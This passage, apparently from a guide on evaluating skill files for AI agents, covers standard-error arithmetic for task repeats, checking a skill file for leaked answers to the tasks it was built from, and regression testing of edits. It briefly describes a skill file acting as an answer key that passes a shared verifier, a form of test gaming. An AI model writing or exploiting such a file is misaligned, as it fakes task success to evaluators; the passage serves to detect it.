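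If *b* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.1, three runs of 50 tasks give a standard error of 4.6 points, and one run of 150 tasks gives 4.0. New tasks therefore reduce the standard error more than repeats do, if the developer can get them. With only 50 tasks, no number of repeats would bring the standard error below 2.8 points.

Someone also needs to check the file for answers to the tasks it was made from. Li and colleagues use a program to search for file names, fixed numbers, copied commands and expected outputs from those tasks. A larger gain on those tasks than on new ones is another warning sign. Zhong and colleagues made this comparison and found no such gap. But the comparison would miss the answer key described above if the new tasks used the same verifier, because the verifier would still check the page elements listed in the key. The writer should therefore work in an environment that doesn't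 reveal what the verifier checks.

Finally, the developer should test the skill file in the library where it will be used, including on tasks it wasn't written for. A new file is one more that the agent could choose wrongly, and edits to an existing file can break tasks the agent previously solved. When Ni and colleagues added proposed edits one at a time, one addition fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke 46. Each edit had looked like the best available on a validation set of 32 tasks.
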